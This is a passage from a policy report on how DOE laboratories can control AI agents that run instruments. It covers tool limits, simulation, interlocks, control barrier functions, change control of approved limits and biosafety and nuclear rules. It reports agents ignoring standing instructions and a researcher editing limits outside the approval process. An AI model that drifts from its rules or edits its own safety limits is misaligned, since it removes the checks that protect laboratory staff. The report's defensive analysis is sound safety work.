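This position works well for a campaign like Polybot's, where people approved every ingredient and setting in advance. It is also clear when an agent's plan includes a chemical that is not on the list, because the work must then wait for a new review. It is less convincing when an agent combines approved ingredients in a dangerous order, such as by adding water to concentrated acid. A trained chemist at the bench would normally catch that mistake, but the authorization may appear to cover the mixture because both liquids are on the list and the quantities are within the limits. The contractor would be responsible for any injury,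 even though the process might not have required anyone to check the order of the steps.

The other position is that AI-planned experiments need rules of their own. Participants in the Denver workshop tried to develop frameworks for separating the decisions software could safely make from those that needed a person. They also recommended several layers of safety systems, with clear procedures for human supervision. Their report doesn't examine DOE's existing safety rules, so it is better evidence that laboratories need to settle these questions than that DOE must write new regulations.

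Laboratories could fill most of the gaps themselves. Part 851 allows contractors to do more than it requires, so Berkeley Lab could add a few lines to its manual about testing agents, checking the order of steps and reviewing model updates. Laboratories can also change their own rules quickly, whereas a DOE order that named particular tests might be out of date before it reached every contract. The best argument for a department-wide rule is that laboratories may soon share the same agents. Without such a rule, Argonne could treat an update as a significant change while Oak Ridge installed it without review.

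A short DOE requirement would probably be enough. It could make each contractor name a person responsible for each AI-directed campaign, decide what an agent must demonstrate before it controls equipment, and specify which changes to the agent require a new approval. The laboratories could work out the details for their own hazards.

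## How can safety limits be enforced on an AI agent that runs instruments?

A laboratory can enforce limits on an AI agent by putting checks between the agent and the instruments and preventing the agent from changing those checks. Ordinary software can handle most of them. The most serious hazards also need a safeguard that still works when the software fails, such as a switch that cuts the power to an overheating furnace. Several research groups have run such checks on real equipment, but the checks did not have to stop a dangerous reaction in any of the tests below.

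### Why a prompt is not enough

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write a rule into its prompt, such as "never heat anything above 50 °C." Like a written rule for staff, this is an administrative control, because it works only if the agent follows it.

Agents don't always follow their instructions. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a chemist's request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. The team found that the language model could stop following its standing instructions in long conversations. Some versions also kept splitting one addition of water into several, despite instructions not to in both the prompt and a later check. The extra water steps are harmless, but the same kind of error could lead an agent to exceed a temperature limit.

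Staff at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, who already use agents on X-ray instruments, advise against relying on the agent for physical safety. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says that if an instrument's built-in software doesn't enforce a limit, the developers should build it into the tools the agent uses. Safety rules in the prompt still help by reducing the number of bad requests that the other checks have to catch.

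### One request, seven checks

Suppose an agent asks a robot to add 5 milliliters of dilute hydrochloric acid to vessel 3 and warm it to 40 °C, which is within the approved limits of 10 milliliters and 50 °C. But vessel 3 still contains bleach from a cleaning step, and the acid would react with it to release chlorine gas.

| Check | Effect on this request | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Passes, because the agent has a tool for adding and heating liquids | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
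| Valid values | Passes, because both numbers are within the limits | Values that are safe separately but not together |
| Chemical compatibility | Rejects it, if the record shows the bleach | Unlisted reactions and unrecorded residue |
| Simulation | Rejects it if the vessel would overflow | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Human approval | A chemist may notice the bleach | Whatever a tired or hurried chemist overlooks |
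| Instrument state | Rejects it if the ventilation is off or another job is using the vessel | A change that no sensor detects |
| Independent interlock | Cuts the heater's power at 60 °C | Every hazard except overheating |

The request passes the first two checks, and the interlock would not respond to chlorine. A laboratory therefore has to identify which check would catch each serious hazard, because even a long list may include only one that would.

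**Permitted tools** work best when each one carries out a complete operation. Du and colleagues recommend giving an agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location, instead of separate tools for moving motors, opening a shutter and reading a detector. The agent then cannot carry out the steps in the wrong order. Similarly, a tool for diluting acid could always add the acid to the water. A simple list of approved chemicals would not control that order, but building it into the tool gives the agent less freedom. Du and colleagues keep direct access to individual devices as an "escape hatch" for setup and diagnosis. A laboratory would probably want to disable this access before an unattended campaign.

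An input can pass a validity check and still be wrong. In the AutoLabs tests, an agent that needed the concentration of a 28 percent ammonia solution entered "ammonia" into its calculation tool instead of "28% ammonia," and the tool returned the wrong concentration. A check that only confirmed that the input named a real chemical would have accepted either entry.

**Simulation** can catch mistakes that depend on the shape of the equipment or on what has already happened. Google's VERID system first tests each set of commands on a virtual copy of a liquid-handling robot. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, report that an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimeters and the trough was 71.2 millimeters long. The agent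 then mixed the liquid with seven tips.

That solution passed the simulation, but concentrated dye clung to the insides of the seven tips and later washed into the samples, adding 4.9 microliters to each 12-microliter dose. If the dye had been a reactive chemical, those samples would have received about 41 percent more of it than the record showed. The simulator had tracked the volumes of liquid but not the film left inside a tip. VERID also has rules against mixing incompatible chemicals, but the team used only dye and water, so its experiments did not test those rules.

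**Human approval** has to apply to the exact commands that will run, because otherwise an agent could get approval for one version and run another. In VERID's supervised runs, the operator's approval was valid only for the script that had passed the simulation. Du and colleagues add that an agent's memory of receiving approval must never replace the authorization record.

**Instrument state** can change while a request waits for approval, so VERID repeats its simulation just before it sends the commands. Agents can also issue several commands at once, so Du and colleagues recommend marking an instrument as busy and rejecting further commands until it is free. They also recommend limiting how quickly an agent can send commands and ensuring that a human operator can take over immediately.

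### Osprey on a working accelerator

Berkeley Lab developed Osprey, a software framework that connects language-model agents to control systems. An Osprey agent writes a complete plan before it uses any tools, as Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) explain in *Osprey*. If plan review is on, a person can approve, edit or reject each step. The framework also separates read-only work, such as analyzing old data, from work that changes equipment settings.

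*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the accelerator at the Advanced Light Source. The accelerator's control system has more than 230,000 channels, each carrying a reading or a setting. A wrong setting can damage equipment or interrupt the beam. Every interruption means at least half an hour of lost time and affects dozens of experiments.

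The test involved insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that affects the X-rays. A user asked the agent to find the smallest and largest gap of each device over the previous three days, then move each device through that range in 30 steps and back, measuring the height of the electron beam five times at each step. The agent found the right channels, wrote the scripts, moved the magnets and plotted the results. The measurements took about an hour, but the preparation took minutes instead of the usual several hours. The plots showed that the direction of movement made no significant difference to the beam.

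The team had set Osprey to require an operator's approval for every change to the control system. Software also analyzed each script before it ran, and the scripts ran in isolated environments that strictly limited what they could read and change. The wording of the request also kept each magnet within a range it had used in the past three days.

Osprey can also enforce lists of channels that an agent may and may not change, and minimum and maximum values for each channel. Hellert and colleagues present these limits as recent additions to the framework and do not report that the limits blocked anything during the test. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do useful work at a major facility under an operator's control, but it provides little evidence about how well the limits block unsafe requests. The team could test this by submitting deliberately unsafe requests on a simulated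 accelerator and counting how many got through.

Operators can change Osprey's approval settings with a short command while it is running. This is convenient for harmless analysis, but before hazardous work a laboratory should decide who may relax the settings and record each change. Control over these settings will matter more as Osprey spreads. Reichel, writing for the Advanced Light Source, reports a goal of installing it in accelerator control rooms at seven national laboratories, including Argonne, Fermilab and Oak Ridge.

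### Can an agent check its own work?

The AutoLabs team measured how much an agent improves when software sends its work back for correction. They wrote five tasks, from preparing eight calibration samples to running a timed synthesis on two plates, and tried 20 versions of the system ten times each. They then compared the amount of each chemical in each vial with a reference answer:

error = √(average of (generated amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount).

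The system checked its own procedures in two ways. Guided checks looked for common mistakes one at a time, such as inconsistent units or missing delays. In an unguided check, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) reviewed the whole procedure up to five times.

| Change to the system | Effect on the error in chemical amounts |
|---|---|
| Unguided check added to a single agent without a reasoning model | 37% lower |
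| Unguided check added to the other versions | More than 50% lower |
| Reasoning model in place of an ordinary one, single agent | 75% lower |
| Reasoning models in place of ordinary ones, several agents | 83% lower |

The best version, which combined several agents, reasoning models and guided checks, had an error of 0.03. If the correct amounts ranged from 0 to 1,000 microliters, the typical error would be 30 microliters. That hardly matters for a large volume of water, but it is 30% of a 100-microliter dose of acid.

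Self-correction clearly helped, but some of the improvement came from using a stronger model, because the unguided reviewer was a reasoning model even when the original agent was not. The reviewer also received the same conversation and standing instructions as the agent, so an error in those could mislead both. The team scored written procedures and used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but an agent and a reviewer built on the same model could still make the same ones.

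An engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the procedures but also missed some errors: absent stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. An uncapped vial of hot solvent could release flammable vapor. Ordinary software could easily check that every heated vial of solvent has a cap, leaving the engineer more time for the chemistry.

AutoLabs already uses mostly ordinary code for its last step, which translates the finished procedure into the robot's file format. The team found this more reliable than having a language model write the file, but the code will also accurately translate a bad procedure.

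### Safe-SDL and the control barrier function

Switching off a hot plate at a fixed temperature limit may be too late, because the plate keeps giving off heat afterward. *Safe-SDL* proposes a control system that slows the heating as the temperature nears the limit.

The first part is the operational design domain, a term borrowed from self-driving cars. It is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, much like a DOE laboratory's operating envelope. Safe-SDL writes it as a list of inequalities:

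C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i}.

The variable x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the contents of each container. A limit of 65 °C on a temperature T becomes T − 65 ≤ 0. Other inequalities can cover incompatible chemicals or areas that a robot arm must not enter.

The second part, the control barrier function, keeps the system inside its limits while it is running. It is a function h(x) that measures the remaining safety margin and is zero at the limit. The controller may use only settings u, such as the heater's power, that satisfy

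L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is how fast the margin would change if the controller did nothing, and the second is the effect of the controller's setting. The third is an allowance that falls to zero as the margin disappears, so the margin can shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. If the agent's command violates the inequality, the controller replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

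For a flask with a limit of 65 °C, the margin is h = 65 − T. Suppose the allowance is 0.1h per minute. The inequality then becomes

heating rate ≤ 0.1 × (65 − T) °C per minute.

| Temperature | Margin | Fastest heating allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 40 °C | 4 °C per minute |
| 45 °C | 20 °C | 2 °C per minute |
| 60 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 °C per minute |
| 65 °C | 0 °C | None |

If the agent requests 2 °C per minute, the controller allows that rate until the flask reaches 45 °C, then gradually reduces the power. At the fastest rate allowed, heating the flask from 45 °C to 63 °C would take 23 minutes. Allowing faster heating would save time but require sharper corrections near the limit, which the equipment might not be able to make.

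The mathematical guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the flask, and on the controller always having a setting that satisfies the inequality. The second condition can fail with the reaction described earlier, which heats itself above about 66 °C even with the hot plate off. A limit of 65 °C can work because the flask still cools at that temperature when the power is off. With a limit of 80 °C, the flask could enter the self-heating range, and no hot plate setting would bring it back under control. The laboratory would need a cooling system or a lower limit.

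Adding a chemical is even harder to undo. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The software rejects the command because a simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. The simulation is the essential safeguard here because no controller can remove the catalyst once it has been added.

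*Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" but gives no measured temperatures and does not name the reaction. It reports no hardware trial of its own and leaves deployment results to future versions. Google's VERID adopted the idea of an operational design domain and used it on a real robot. It ran a check before each set of commands, and the work used dye and water, so it did not test whether a barrier function can control a hot reaction.

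### Safeguards that fail separately

Two safeguards provide much less protection if the same fault can disable both. Suppose a software limit and a power cutoff each fail in 1 of every 100 cases of overheating. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 case in 10,000.

Now suppose that both read the same temperature probe, and that a faulty probe accounts for half of each safeguard's failures. The probability that both fail rises to about

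0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.005, or 1 case in 200.

That is 50 times as often, although neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own. A probe in the wrong flask, as in the hot plate incidents described earlier, would have the same effect, because both safeguards would register a safe temperature while the other flask overheated.

An agent that can run code on the computer that enforces its limits could disable those limits by accident while fixing something else. Du and colleagues warn that add-ons for Pi, an open-source program for running agents, have all the permissions of the person using Pi. They recommend reviewing and restricting outside code before connecting it to an instrument.

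The last safeguard should have its own sensor and its own way of stopping the hazard, and the agent should not be able to reset it. *Safe-SDL* recommends running the final layer of control on dedicated hardware. For pressure vessels, it also calls for relief valves and rupture disks, which open under excess pressure without a computer.

### The Toronto campaign

The University of Toronto's *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published in November 2026, records in unusual detail how an agent worked within limits. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, studied ways to turn p-toluidine, a simple chemical, into an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. It proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four strengths. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in 28 wells of a plastic plate. The agent then chose the order in which an instrument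 measured the wells and which measurements to repeat.

A researcher approved the campaign's limits once. The limits covered the objective, how results were scored, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on a separate control before the agent could act. The agent could then submit measurements without asking each time. The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

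The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes:

| Reason | Refusals | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | Agent's server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's server |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent's server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's server |
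| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

The first refusal is the most reassuring because the software blocked the agent when it tried to start an injection before it had permission, and the agent then asked the researcher to enable it. The other refusals mostly prevented wasted measurements and congestion. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed the injection limit, so the campaign did not test those checks.

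The checks were also only partly independent of the agent. The instrument's computer enforced the list of approved methods, but the software that ran the agent apparently enforced the limits on wells and injections, so a serious fault in that software could have removed them. This design was reasonable for measuring tiny samples, but a temperature limit on a reactor should also be enforced on the reactor itself.

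### When someone changes the limits

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record, outside the approval process.

The change did no harm because the campaign used exactly 20 injections and never needed the higher limit. (Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign and did not count toward it.) But the episode showed that anyone able to edit the campaign record could change which requests the software accepted, because the software checked every request against that record. In another laboratory, the same kind of edit could raise a temperature limit from 65 °C to 80 °C, and every later check would use the new limit.

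Laboratories therefore need to control changes to the limits as carefully as they control the agent. The people who approved the original limits should also approve any change, and the original limits should remain in force until they do. Berkeley Lab's planning software already works this way when a chemist adds a new hazard. The instrument's computer could also keep its own copy of the approved limits and stop if the campaign record no longer matches. Approval has to be quick, because researchers who can't easily make a reasonable change will work around the process, as happened in Toronto.

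An agent's behavior can also change as it learns. Du and colleagues recommend that an agent propose updates to its stored memories and skills rather than make them itself. Experts should test and approve each update before other agents rely on it, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the Toronto campaign. It is designed to block new requests and prevent new results from restarting the agent, but to let an injection already in progress finish. That is sensible for this instrument, but on a chemical reactor, an emergency stop would also have to turn off the heat and stop adding ingredients while keeping the cooling and ventilation on. A laboratory can test such a stop with water before using anything hazardous.

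### Agents that check the chemistry

The Toronto checks controlled access to the instrument but did not assess whether the reactions were hazardous. The team suggests adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that several of its members helped develop, to assess hazards before anyone approves the limits. This is a good time to review hazards because people can still replace a dangerous ingredient.

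An older system, ChemCrow, gives a language model tools for chemistry, including some for safety. According to *Safe-SDL*, ChemCrow checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and uses standard hazard classifications to warn about explosive products or block their synthesis. Such lists are reliable for known substances, but they can't cover a compound that nobody has made. A language model can assess unfamiliar mixtures, but it may also miss hazards, as the LABSHIELD tests showed. If the same model plans an experiment and checks it, the check is more likely to miss the hazards that the plan missed.

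A laboratory can reduce the risk by letting a safety agent reject or question an experiment but never approve one. A false alarm would then cause some delay, and the other checks could still catch a hazard the agent missed. This works only if the chemists who review the plan still look for hazards themselves when the agent finds none.

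## What changes when the materials are biological, radioactive or explosive?

Work with these materials needs approvals beyond ordinary work authorization, because the harm from a mistake can spread far beyond the bench. Microbes multiply, radioactive dust can contaminate a building, and an explosion can kill people in the next room. An AI-planned campaign would have to stay within limits that a biosafety committee, DOE or explosives specialists had already accepted. The nuclear rules are probably the best model for AI-chosen experiments, because they set out what to do when a new experiment may fall outside the original safety analysis.

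### The microbiology platform at Pacific Northwest

The Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2) grows and tests microbes without oxygen. It started work in January 2026, according to PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026). Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, installed its 14 robots and 18 instruments under a $4.7 million contract, SynBioBeta reports. The platform can put DNA into cells with an electric pulse, incubate up to 14 plates of cultures and measure the results, as described in EMSL's *Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2)*. (EMSL, the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory, is the DOE facility at Pacific Northwest that houses the platform.)

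The best-documented organism in this work is *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium that may help extract metals from rock. EMSL's description doesn't give a containment level. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for the deadliest viruses. Laboratories normally handle this strain, KT2440, at level 1, so AMP2 probably doesn't need much containment for it. AMP2's sealed enclosure keeps oxygen away from the microbes, but doesn't by itself make the platform suitable for dangerous ones.

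Accounts differ on how much the AI decides. EMSL's flyer *Revolutionizing the American Bioeconomy Through AMP2* (2025) describes experimentation "guided by AI agents." But in March 2026, a team leader at PNNL said they were still "working toward" having AI pick the most important samples. *DigiPhen* (Wiley, Cintolesi and colleagues, August 2026) reports that people can set up experiments by hand or with AI agents, but that having agents select which growth conditions or genetic changes to study in depth was still "in progress."

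The most detailed example comes from Choudhury, Czajka and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Intelligence*. Over one week, three researchers used AI agents to analyze data from four engineered strains of *P. putida* and work out why some released more of a useful acid. The agents passed findings between the researchers and started about 18 percent of the system's actions themselves. One researcher then wrote the plan for the next experiments, which included switching off or deleting particular genes.

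The team compared this arrangement with two AI agents that worked alone on the same data. It listed 26 findings and proposals from all three efforts, of which the researchers and their agents had produced 25 and the two solo agents 17 and 18. The comparison favors the group, because it could draw on three experts' knowledge and the people who developed the arrangement did the scoring. The one item the group missed, which one of the solo agents caught, was that *P. putida* might not suit the platform, because the bacterium needs oxygen and AMP2 is designed to work without it.

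### Four laboratories, one project

AMP2 is part of the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), which Pacific Northwest runs with Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge contributes a laboratory for measuring plants. The project's plants include field pennycress, which can draw nickel out of soil. Berkeley Lab is developing biological AI models that could "eventually control AI agents to manage investigations autonomously."

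Argonne's part would give AI the most freedom, because its agents would choose the material as well as the conditions. In Argonne's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*, agents design new proteins and turn the designs into laboratory plans, and humanoid robots make and test the proteins. Argonne describes this as work in progress and does not report a completed campaign.

Stiffler (2026), in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*, reported the groundbreaking in October for a much larger successor to AMP2. The building will hold more than 100 automated instruments and should open by 2030, according to EMSL. AMP2 is due to accept proposals from outside researchers in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Outside users will probably bring a wider range of organisms, and reviewers will know less about some of them than they do about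 *P. putida*.

### What a biosafety committee reviews

Part 851, the worker safety regulation, requires contractors that work with disease-causing organisms or toxins to have a biosafety committee and keep an inventory of these agents. The committee reviews the work, containment level, facilities and staff training. For genetically modified organisms, the main guidance is from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which calls for a committee of at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they start, while others need only a notice or are exempt.

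NIH plans to replace these guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers all biohazards, including natural disease-causing microbes, and would apply to every project involving them at any institution that receives NIH money. Work that another federal agency oversees could proceed with that agency's approval. The draft excludes modified plants and covers modified microbes only if they pose a known or potential risk to human health. Much of OPAL's current work might therefore fall outside it. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

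Neither set of rules was written for experiments chosen by AI, but a committee could review an AI-planned campaign much as a chemist reviews a list of powders. It would approve particular strains, the genes the agent may change, and the sources of any added DNA.

Limits on quantity help much less than they do in chemistry. Half a gram of powder stays half a gram, but one bacterium that doubles every hour can become

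2³⁰ ≈ 1 billion bacteria in 30 hours,

if it has enough food. The committee therefore has to control which organisms the agent can make and whether they can escape, as well as how much it starts with.

### Dangerous biological research

On July 20, 2026, the White House approved a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful. It replaced a 2024 policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The new policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment (United States Government, 2026). Research counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of them and could seriously harm society.

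An experiment can meet the definition even if nobody intends the outcome. An agent told to make a microbe hardier could meet the first half, because greater stability is one of the listed outcomes. The second half would probably not apply to *P. putida* in a metal-recovery project, but it might apply to a microbe that infects people or crops. Because the definition calls for a judgment about consequences, a person should make that judgment before the campaign and again when the results are surprising.

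The lead researcher must keep checking the work as it proceeds. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and inform the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report it can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These requirements are hard to meet when a campaign runs all weekend without anyone reading the results.

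Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still get funding, but an independent federal body must review it first, with a target of 90 days for the review. An agent therefore can't start such research just because the last result looked promising.

The policy mostly exempts purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make them. In an ordinary laboratory, weeks may separate the design from the experiment, and somebody has to order the materials. A platform like the one Argonne plans could move from design to experiment without a pause. The handover from design to robot is the obvious place for a human check, because the policy starts to apply there.

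The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and will hinder infectious disease research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Broad categories are also hard to turn into rules that software can apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and DOE does not appear to have published any yet.

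### Deliberate misuse

Someone might also try to use an automated laboratory to cause harm. The main defenses are controlling who has access, screening what they order and keeping records of what they do.

EMSL chooses its outside users through competitive proposals, so people review a project before its team gets access. An AI agent complicates this because the agent, rather than the person who submits a goal, may write the individual requests. The laboratory can link each agent to a named user and give it no more access than that user has.

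A second check applies when a laboratory buys synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, for recipients of federal life sciences funding. Recipients will have to use certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

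The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and NTI wants Congress to close that gap. DOE's biology laboratories are presumably covered, because they are federally funded. But a supplier sees only the order, not the experimental campaign it belongs to. In OPAL, one laboratory may design a protein, another may make it and a third may test it, so each could see only a harmless-looking part of a worrying project. A shared record of who requested what, and why, would make such a project easier to spot.

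### How much radioactive material is in the building?

For radioactive materials, the rules depend first on how much is present. 10 CFR Part 830, DOE's nuclear safety regulation, has special requirements for facilities in three hazard categories. An accident could have serious effects off site at a Category 1 facility, across the site at a Category 2 facility, and only locally at a Category 3 facility.

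DOE publishes a threshold for each radioactive isotope. If a building contains several isotopes, the contractor divides each amount by its threshold and adds up the results. The building reaches the category if

amount₁ / threshold₁ + amount₂ / threshold₂ + … ≥ 1.

In DOE's 1992 standard, Category 3 begins at 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 or about 0.15 grams of americium-241. Suppose a laboratory has 4.2 grams of the plutonium and 0.06 grams of the americium. The sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, just below the line. If an agent requests another 0.03 grams of americium, the sum rises to 1.1, and 30 milligrams of material have put the whole building under a stricter set of rules. (A 2018 version of the standard has different thresholds, so the contractor has to know which one applies.)

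Software can add up the material in the building, provided that it includes waste and other users' material. It should block the request until a person has dealt with it.

A facility in any of the three categories needs a safety basis, which DOE must approve. The safety basis consists of a documented safety analysis, which describes the work and its possible accidents, and the controls that the analysis relies on. For example, the controls may require the ventilation to run whenever a container is open.

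AI-planned work with radioactive material seems to be rare. PNNL lists five sites for autonomous research, including AMP2 and robot boats, and does not describe any of them as handling radioactive material.

### The unreviewed safety question

An unreviewed safety question is a change or discovery that may fall outside the analysis DOE approved. Part 830 requires the contractor to check for one before changing equipment or procedures described in the analysis, or running an experiment that the analysis doesn't cover. The contractor mainly asks whether an accident could become more likely or more severe, or whether a new kind of accident could occur. If so, DOE must approve the change first. The change may still be safe, but nobody has yet shown DOE that it is.

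In an invented example, an agent looks for the best way to dissolve a radioactive ceramic. The safety analysis covers samples of up to 5 grams in dilute nitric acid at up to 80 °C, and its worst-case accident is a spill.

| What happens | Inside the analysis? | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes 70 °C instead of 60 °C | Yes | Runs the experiment |
| It proposes a 6-gram sample | No, a spill could release more | Asks DOE first |
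| It proposes adding a flammable solvent | No, a fire would be a new kind of accident | Asks DOE first |
| An approved mixture gives off gas that nobody expected | The analysis may be wrong | Makes the equipment safe, tells DOE and investigates |

A seemingly small change of ingredient can cause a dangerous reaction. In 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radioactive material. Workers had packed the waste with a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one, and the wheat-based litter reacted with nitrate salts in the drum. A list of approved materials that included "cat litter" without specifying the type would have allowed both.

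Laboratories could use the same process for AI-chosen experiments that involve no radioactive material. The process, like approval of an operating envelope, involves comparing a plan with what people have already analyzed rather than judging whether it looks dangerous. Software could approve the case in the first row of the table by itself and send the next two to a specialist. The case in the last row needs a sensor that detects the gas and a rule to stop if a reading is unexpected.

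The process is too slow to repeat for every experiment, so the contractor would use it once for the whole campaign. It also works only if the analysis states its assumptions. If the analysts assumed the ceramic would be dry but didn't write that down, neither the software nor a new employee could identify a wet sample as a change.

### Explosives

Part 851 also requires contractors to follow DOE's explosives safety standard. The standard's basic principle is to expose the fewest people possible to the least explosive for the shortest time. Each work area has limits on the amount of explosive and the number of people allowed inside.

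The limits depend partly on the distance to other people. A common formula for protecting occupied buildings from blast is

D = 40 × W^(1/3),

where D is the distance in feet and W is the weight of explosive in pounds, adjusted for its power. One pound needs 40 feet and eight pounds need 80. Flying fragments can travel much farther, so the rules often require more distance than the formula gives. For very small samples, a laboratory can use shields and barriers instead.

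As with the mixed powders, an agent would have to stay within the limit for the whole room as well as the limit for each sample. If the room limit is 50 grams and each sample weighs 2 grams, the room can hold at most 25 samples, and scraps and anything waiting for disposal count toward the 50 grams.

The standard also sorts operations by how likely an accidental explosion is. The riskiest include pressing, dry machining and developing new explosives, and operators must do these remotely from a protected place. The rules would therefore normally keep people away from the first tests of any explosive an AI invented.

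Explosives are hard to optimize safely because the property researchers want is closely tied to the hazard. A search that rewards only energy could easily lead to compounds that detonate when dropped. Researchers would need to set a minimum level of stability and confirm that tiny samples meet it before allowing the agent to request larger ones.

The best-documented autonomous experiments at the weapons laboratories, Livermore's dye mixing and Sandia's light steering, did not involve explosives.

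### Keeping people away from the hazard

Robots have an advantage with all three kinds of material because they can't be infected or develop cancer. Even moving the operator across the room helps. Radiation from a small source falls in proportion to the square of the distance, so a person 3 meters away receives about a hundredth of the dose they would receive at 30 centimeters.

However, technicians are exposed to radiation when they repair the robot. Suppose a chemist receives 2 millirem for each sample prepared by hand, or 600 millirem for 300 samples. A robot takes over the work but breaks down once every 75 samples, and each repair exposes a technician to 50 millirem. For 300 samples, the total dose falls to 200 millirem. But if the laboratory uses the robot to run 900 samples, the 12 repairs bring the total staff dose back up to 600 millirem, the same as when the chemist prepared 300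 by hand.

Repairs can also be more dangerous than the original work. If a robot jams while holding a sensitive explosive, somebody has to approach it, and a fault in a sealed microbiology enclosure may mean opening it while cultures are growing. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step can make both situations worse. For these materials, a laboratory should plan how to recover from a breakdown before the campaign starts, and the agent should stop after a fault until a person decides what to do.

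## Who oversees the laboratories, and how do they learn from accidents?

The contractor that operates a DOE laboratory checks its own safety first. DOE's local site office, a separate DOE assessment office and the department's Inspector General can then check the contractor. DOE has long required contractors to report accidents and near misses in a standard form, but at least one laboratory's contract has not included that requirement since August 2026. The reporting system was already poorly suited to automated laboratories, because contractors did not have to mention that software had planned the work.

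### Four layers of oversight

Each contractor has an assurance system of inspections, audits and records to find and fix its own problems. The Department of Energy's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2025), which covers nuclear energy facilities, calls for federal overseers to use the results of these systems "wherever appropriate." This avoids duplicate inspections, but overseers who rely on a contractor's records will miss any problems the contractor didn't record.

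The DOE site office supervises the contractor directly. It is part of what DOE calls line management, an "unbroken chain of responsibility" that starts with the energy secretary. A DOE representative monitors each major facility or group of smaller ones, and is normally the first federal official to hear about an accident.

The Office of Enterprise Assessments sends its own teams to review safety and security, but it doesn't manage any laboratories or make policy. It also enforces Part 851, the worker safety regulation, according to the Department of Energy's *Enforcement Regulations and Directives*. The Inspector General investigates fraud, waste and abuse, and can also review how the department runs a whole program.

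If an AI agent overheated a furnace on three nights and ruined only the samples, the contractor's own system would be the only layer of oversight likely to detect it. The site office would hear about it if someone at the laboratory thought it worth reporting. The assessment office gives priority to nuclear projects and other work where an accident could be severe, so it might never look at that furnace. However, its priorities also include systems with widespread effects, such as connected computer networks, so an AI platform shared by several laboratories might qualify.

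### Occurrence reports

Contractors use occurrence reports to notify the Department of Energy (DOE) of accidents, near misses and other abnormal events. DOE Order 232.2A, *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), set the rules for these reports and listed 70 criteria, each with a fixed level of seriousness. Staff had two hours after discovering an event to decide which criteria it met, and the level determined the deadlines.

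| Level | Examples | First notice to DOE | Written report | Reports, fiscal 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death, or an explosion that disrupts operations | Within 2 hours | Within 2 business days, final version within 60 days | 369 (9.2%) |
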